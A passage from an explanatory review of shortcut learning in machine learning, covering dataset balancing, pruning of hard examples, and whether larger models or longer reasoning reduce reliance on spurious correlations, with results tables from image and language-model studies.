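Results are similarly mixed for medical data outside radiology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre influenced predictions from tissue images in every model tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 such models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), though none was fully robust. Larger collections may come from more centres, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. For health records, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports only modest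 gains from pooling data across several institutions, with the clearest benefit where local data were scarce.

### Balancing words, then pairs of words

Balancing the hospitals is comparatively easy because there is one known nuisance variable, the hospital, and it is not part of what pneumonia looks like. Text is harder to balance. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that too little balancing leaves shortcuts in a text dataset, while too much makes the task impossible to learn.

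Their example of too little balancing is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" means. It will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it can only guess the label of "good" by itself.

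Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each one again with the opposite label. The XOR rule, which gives 1 for different digits and 0 for equal ones, illustrates the effect. The four phrases follow the same rule if "not" and "good" count as 1 and "very" and "bad" as 0.

| Phrase | Label | Digits | Correct answer | Answer added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very bad | negative | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
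| very good | positive | 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not bad | positive | 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | negative | 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the last column included, every input has both answers, so nobody could learn anything from the data. The pairs that were a shortcut in the first example are therefore the whole task in the second. Balancing every combination of words in longer texts also leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes every spurious correlation and still leaves enough to learn from.

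They doubt that anyone should look for it, because understanding language depends on defaults. When they wrote, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, but it would have been Donald Trump if the question was about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*. If each name were correct equally often in a dataset, a model would not learn a default from it. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between occupations and gender, which they think models should not use as defaults.

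This is a convincing argument against perfect balance, but few people need perfect balance. Someone who knows that "sleeping" signals a contradiction only because of how workers wrote the sentences can balance that word and leave "not" alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and improves generalisation. Their argument rules out an automatic procedure that balances everything, because it can't distinguish which correlations are part of the language.

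From 2018, researchers used adversarial filtering to build several language benchmarks, discarding the examples that an existing model solved easily. Larger models then scored well on the filtered benchmarks within a year or two, and researchers responded by building new ones. Accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on its successor HellaSwag, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe this as an arms race in which bigger models learned increasingly subtle spurious correlations. The scores are consistent with that account, but they would also have risen if the models had become better at the tasks.

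"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing: The Lost Battle Against Spurious Correlations" proposes adding more text with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, relying less on large labelled training sets, and letting models decline to answer. Its example is the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could come from a delighted or a disappointed viewer. A sentiment classifier labelled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of words like "great". When a model must always choose a label, using such a clue carries no disadvantage.

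### Removing the hardest examples

Developers can also choose which examples to train on instead of addressing individual correlations. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that a few training examples caused nearly all the harm from a spurious correlation. They drew a line through 100 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, all from one class, and later drew the same line on test pictures from another class. When the 100 photographs were easy for networks to learn, the line had almost no effect on the trained network. When they were the hardest ones, the network assigned almost all of the marked test pictures to the wrong class.

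This makes sense because the network soon has no error left on easy pictures for the line to reduce. On hard pictures the error persists, and using the line is the simplest way to remove it. The network did learn to use the line from easy pictures in the first few passes, but later stopped.

In one experiment, 10% of the men and none of the women in a set of celebrity portraits wore glasses. Networks trained on these portraits to tell men from women often misclassified women with glasses. Removing a small share of the hardest portraits of each sex, without using any information about who wore glasses, made these mistakes much less common. Removing even the easiest 97% of the portraits of men with glasses did not reduce them.

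However, removing the hardest examples works only when the shortcut is weak. In Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, a network learns the background so readily that it finds nearly every picture with the usual background easy. The hardest pictures are mostly exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, and removing them would strengthen the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels, which record the bird and background in each picture, to remove only the hardest pictures with the usual background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75% to 91%. On a language task where negation signals contradiction, it rose from 66% to 76%.

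Many developers prune data to save computation, not to remove shortcuts. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, made a broader comparison on ten datasets with known shortcuts. A coreset is a small part of a dataset chosen to stand in for the whole. The table gives some of their worst-group accuracies for networks trained on 40% of the data. An example's difficulty is how far a trained network's prediction was from the correct label.

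| Data | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% | Random, balanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58% | 75% | 30% | 83% |
| UrbanCars | 45% | 52% | 16% | 64% |
| CivilComments | 77% | 63% | 43% | 72% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 59% | 38% | 79% | 71% |

Keeping the hardest examples helped on the first two datasets, as expected if most exceptions are hard. For hair colour, keeping the easiest examples worked much better. On online comments, keeping the hardest examples did worse than choosing at random, and so did even balancing the data with group labels.

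The hardest examples were also a poor choice for very small coresets. They were useful only when they made up more than about 10% of the data on Waterbirds, and more than 40% on MetaShift, another photograph collection. Some of the hardest examples have wrong labels or are too unusual for the network to learn much from. When Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the groups and then chose the hardest examples within each, the networks did no better than with random examples from the same groups, and often did worse.

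Their results therefore conflict less with Mulchandani and Kim's than they seem to. When the shortcut is strong, hard examples are worth keeping because many of them are exceptions to it. But when all the examples contain the shortcut, a model is most likely to learn it from the hard ones. A developer who doesn't know how strong the shortcut is can't tell from a difficulty score alone whether to keep an example.

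### Finding the exceptions without labels

Fazla and Hashemi try to solve this by scoring each example twice. They train one network to be as biased as possible by giving extra weight to whatever it already finds easy. They then train a second network to learn what the first one missed. On Waterbirds, the first score mostly reflects the background and the second mostly reflects the bird. Their method keeps examples that the biased network finds hard, which are mostly exceptions, and fills the remaining places from the others, using the second score to avoid relying on birds that are hard to recognise. An ordinary network trained on the chosen 10% of the data did better on the worst group than one trained on everything:

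| Data | Worst group, all data | Worst group, chosen 10% | Average, all data | Average, chosen 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81% | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Coloured digits | 57% | 83% | 76% | 92% |
| MetaShift | 73% | 79% | 87% | 85% |
| UrbanCars | 66% | 84% | 83% | 87% |

A random 10% of Waterbirds gave only 62% accuracy on the worst group, so the result depended on which examples were chosen. The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that most examples contain the shortcut and that networks learn it before the real feature. If the real feature were easier to learn, the biased network would learn it instead, and the two scores would swap.

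Other methods that supposedly need no group labels use them indirectly. Many look for exceptions early in training, while the network still gets them wrong, and developers usually choose when to look by checking results on validation data with group labels, as Kumar (2026) notes in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. Kumar looks after training, when the network has memorised the exceptions individually and its answers for them should be fragile. Blurring each training picture changed the network's answer for 169 of the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds and 293 of the other 4,555 pictures. A second round of training that gave more weight to the pictures whose answers changed raised worst-group accuracy from 57% to 81%, compared with 86% when the true groups were known. Kumar tried this on one dataset, with a single training run.

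The scores of different methods are hard to compare. Before any correction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57% in Kumar's experiment, 75% in Mulchandani and Kim's and 81% in Fazla and Hashemi's, so some of the difference in the final scores comes from the training set-up.

A method can make use of the exceptions to a shortcut without discarding the other data. *SAGE* (2026) groups similar pictures and generates synthetic ones for the groups with too few, reaching 89.5% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) treats the sentences that a small, weak model gets wrong as exceptions. During training, the method mixes the network's internal representation of each ordinary sentence with that of an exception that has the same label. On a language-inference task, accuracy rose from 62% to 76%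 on test sentences designed to defeat the shortcut and stayed at about 85% on ordinary ones.

None of these methods can do much if the shortcut and the real feature both fit every example, as with the stars and moons that always appeared in the same corners. The dataset then has no exceptions to keep, reweight or copy, so someone has to collect or construct them. For the robot arm, recordings of one extra object were enough, but the experimenters knew that the camera viewpoint was the problem.

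Filtering also has to happen before training. Yang and colleagues trained image networks on data containing a rare spurious pattern, then trained them for the same number of passes without the examples that contained it. The networks still relied on the pattern about as much as before. A second deletion method, which estimates the examples' influence on the network and subtracts it, did no better. *Better than Balancing* instead uses influence estimates to find the examples that contribute most to a shortcut, and removes them before training the final classifier. This was effective at reducing the bias.

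## Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

A developer can train a larger model, rather than change the data, in the hope that it learns the intended rule instead of a shortcut. A small network may be unable to represent the intended rule, leaving a shortcut as the best it can do. A larger network can represent both, but training may not find the intended rule. Gradient descent favours strong, simple features in large networks too, and in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, extra parameters made it easier to memorise the exceptions to a shortcut.

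"Scale" can also mean adding parameters, adding training data, or letting a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers, and the evidence differs for each.

### Proofs that need more layers

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested whether larger networks can apply a rule that smaller ones can't. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. For example, if A and B are facts and the rules are "A and B imply C" and "C implies D", then D follows in two steps. The networks learned to answer both immediately and after writing out the steps.

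Randomly generated problems of this kind contain shortcuts. A statement that appears many times in a problem is more likely to be provable (a correlation of 0.43), and so is a statement in a problem with many rules (0.28). Vompa and Tammet therefore added altered copies of the problems, with nearly the same counts but the opposite answers. This reduced the two correlations to 0.08 and 0.02.

They then kept the amount of data fixed and increased the number of layers from eight to 128. With eight layers, immediate answers were less accurate than step-by-step ones. The deepest networks closed this gap for proofs of up to six steps, the longest in the training data, even on test problems generated by a different procedure. For longer proofs, writing out the steps still worked better.

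Depth probably helps because each layer works on the results of the one before, so a network needs several layers to carry out several steps. Adding capacity through feed-forward layers, which process each symbol separately, made no consistent difference and did not improve the standard networks.

This is good evidence that a larger network can learn an intended rule that a smaller one can't. It doesn't show that depth overcomes a strong shortcut, because Vompa and Tammet added layers only after weakening the shortcuts. Weakening them didn't always help. On proofs of up to six steps, it improved immediate answers by about seven percentage points in eight-layer networks that also learned to write out the steps, but didn't improve them in eight-layer networks that didn't. Vompa and Tammet suggest that if a network can reduce its error only through shortcuts, removing the shortcuts leaves it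 with nothing to learn from.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

For images, much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions from the web. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each possible class, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picking the closest match. CLIP models did far better than earlier image networks on standard tests of distribution shift. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. The tests could therefore miss shortcuts that CLIP had learned from its own training data.

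CounterAnimal is a test built from photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. The backgrounds were labelled by hand, and one small CLIP model was used to find animals that it recognised less often on some backgrounds than on others. For each of 45 animals, the test includes photographs with the model's best and worst backgrounds, about 13,000 in total. The model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures against the sky but 42% in trees.

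Larger models lost less accuracy on the unusual backgrounds. The table shows CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned pictures. The last column is the error rate on unusual backgrounds divided by the rate on usual ones.

| Network, from smallest to largest | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
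| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the drops in accuracy that larger models are more robust. This is true in the sense that matters most to users, because unusual backgrounds add about half as many mistakes for the largest model as for the smallest. But the largest model also makes about half as many mistakes on usual backgrounds. Unusual backgrounds nearly double the error rate at every model size, so the larger models may have become better at recognising animals in general without relying less on the background.

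*From What to How* (2025) gives similar results for a different test. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing pictures of a class from misleading pictures that share a spurious feature with it. They were also better at distinguishing the class from unrelated classes, so this improvement too may have been general.

More training data helped much less than more parameters. Going from 400 million LAION pictures to two billion reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Training on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection about half the size of LAION-2B, gave drops of 16.1 and 9.4 points for the same two models. This fits the view that a larger dataset gathered in the same way keeps the same biases. The comparison is a little unfair to LAION because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs using a model trained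 on LAION pictures, so the test may include patterns that are stronger in LAION than elsewhere.

Later work questions whether the background causes the drops. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so it looks different from one standing in water, and it may be farther from the camera. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated each animal from its background before classifying it. For some large CLIP models, the gap between the two sets of photographs hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals. If so, the largest models may rely on backgrounds less than CounterAnimal suggests.

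### Pictures that misled GPT-4o

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by generating pictures with and without a suspected clue. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures.

1. They collected 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of about 56,000 in existing tests.
2. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that a spurious correlation seemed to explain. This left 194. A person with an umbrella on a sunny day, for example, might lead a model to answer that it is raining.
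3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
4. They kept a question only if the feature reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models on SpuriVerse, a set of 124 questions that each involve a different spurious pattern. The models scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original pictures, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

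GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is uninformative because the model had already got these questions wrong. A model that couldn't interpret the pictures would have done about as well as guessing, so scores below that level suggest that the same features misled the other models too. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, scored best on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, at about 50%.

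Two families of open models allow a comparison by size.

| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions but worse on the misleading ones. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on the original pictures and about the same on the generated ones. With only 124 original pictures, the Llama difference amounts to eight questions and the Qwen difference to five. The results show no clear benefit from size, but they are too uncertain to show harm.

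Asking three of the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score on the original pictures from 16% to 25% but didn't help the other two. Warning them that the picture might contain misleading features raised all three scores to between 42% and 52%. The models could evidently answer some of these questions correctly but didn't do so by default.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a small dataset, had a much larger effect. Yang, Lee and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patterns for testing and trained on most of the others. These results are for the smaller Qwen model.

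| Additional training | Original pictures, unseen patterns | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

After training on generated pictures, the smaller Llama model also improved on unseen patterns, from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to ignore distractions and attend to the whole scene. They suggest that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because models rely on shortcuts to do well on them.

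The improvement may partly come from another shortcut. The most obvious clue suggested the wrong answer in every training picture, so a model could have learned to avoid the obvious answer. That would work on new misleading pictures but fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions would make this shortcut less reliable, and doing so reduced both the gain on misleading pictures and the loss on ordinary ones. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from this shortcut.

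### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) varied the size of language models while keeping the shortcut the same. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each type of fact had its own sentence structure, defined as a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, sentences about countries might say that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The models could therefore use the structure to tell which type of fact to supply.

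The experimenters then put facts of one type into the sentence structure used for another. For example, they put a place and its country into a sentence built like those about genres. They also reworded the original sentence with a new structure.

| Parameters | Original sentence | Another type's structure | Drop in points | Reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 51 | 53% |
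| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 41 | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 54 | 84% |

Rewording reduced accuracy much less in the larger models than in the smallest, but using another type's sentence structure reduced it about as much. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by only ten points with rewording, but by 54 with another type's structure. Most of that larger drop therefore came from what the model had learned to associate with the other structure, rather than from the unfamiliar form of the sentence. Replacing words with their opposites while keeping the structure had little effect, and all three models still answered at least 90% correctly.

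The study's design makes this result less surprising. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral so that it wouldn't reveal the type of fact. A person who read only that Paris has a fundamental association with something couldn't tell that the answer should be a country. In the fine-tuning data, sentence structure was the clearest indication of the type of fact, and it had no exceptions, so nothing in the data would lead a larger model to learn a different rule.

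Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks with ordinary instructions. When asked to classify the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with some wordings and 36% with others, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%. But they had sorted the wordings by whether the model answered correctly with a closely related one, so part of the gap comes from the sorting. They call the results for the commercial models speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the instructions. They didn't test any reasoning models.

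### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and usually do better when it is longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes the answers worse. In one task, a model had to predict students' grades (0 to 10) from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor in the real data, with a correlation of 0.73.

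Nine models were tested on data about 500 students, with varying amounts of reasoning requested. Without examples to learn from, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini became less accurate as they reasoned longer. DeepSeek R1 also got worse over part of the range. Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini and QwQ 32B) showed no clear trend. When the models decided for themselves how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse with longer reasoning.

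Without extended reasoning, Opus 4's grade predictions mostly followed study hours. With more reasoning, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were much weaker predictors of grades. All nine models became more accurate when the prompt included the details and grades of eight or 16 other students. With these examples, Opus 4's predictions continued to follow study hours however long it reasoned, and reasoning length made little difference to the accuracy of eight of the nine models.

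This differs from a shortcut that a network learns from a training set, because without examples the models had no data on these students and relied on general assumptions about what affects grades. Longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to justify giving weight to other plausible factors. A few examples corrected this, which is encouraging where examples are available.

Other tasks were trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant material. In one, the question was how many fruits there were, given an apple, an orange and some irrelevant probabilities. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. R1's reasoning length was not fixed in this test, so its confusion may have caused the long answers instead of resulting from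 them. When Gema and colleagues set the length, R1's accuracy did not show this pattern, but Opus 4's still fell with longer reasoning.

A variant of this task gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. The questions imitated famous puzzles but had trivial answers. One mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often applied the famous puzzle's complicated solution. When irrelevant statements were added, making the resemblance less obvious, o3 answered more accurately. Its errors thus depended on a superficial resemblance to a familiar problem.

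Gema and colleagues also tested tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning did little harm on these tasks, so model size and reasoning length appear to have different effects. It also didn't reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. These results are specific to the nine models tested, all from 2025.

### Trick questions and easy questions in 2026

Language models now do much better on average on questions that invite a careless answer. SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with over 200 questions, including trick questions, designed to be easy for people without special knowledge but hard for language models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable has scored 81.9%, and SimpleBench's maintainers have since crossed out the claim on its website that people outperform every model. The improvement doesn't come from size alone, because developers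 have also changed the training data and methods and made models reason for longer.

High average scores can hide occasional failures. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with one original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

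The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The designers chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and where failure would seem absurd to people, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

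A model can answer inconsistently without relying on a shortcut. If it is right 97% of the time and its mistakes occur independently at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Much of the fall from 97% to 86% could therefore come from scattered mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The models may simply have misread small details in the pictures.

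To show that a shortcut causes the errors, an experimenter has to change the suspected clue without changing the correct answer. If a model miscounts the mugs without steam, it may be assuming that a mug of coffee has steam, or it may just be bad at counting. The experimenter could move the steam from some mugs to others, keeping the number without steam the same. Errors that changed with which mugs had steam would suggest that the model is making the assumption, while errors that depended on how crowded the picture was would suggest that it counts badly.

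A model can also be consistent and still rely on a shortcut. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's marker will give the same wrong answer for every marked X-ray of a healthy patient. Kelly and colleagues' variants would expose such a shortcut only if one of them happened to change the cue it depends on.
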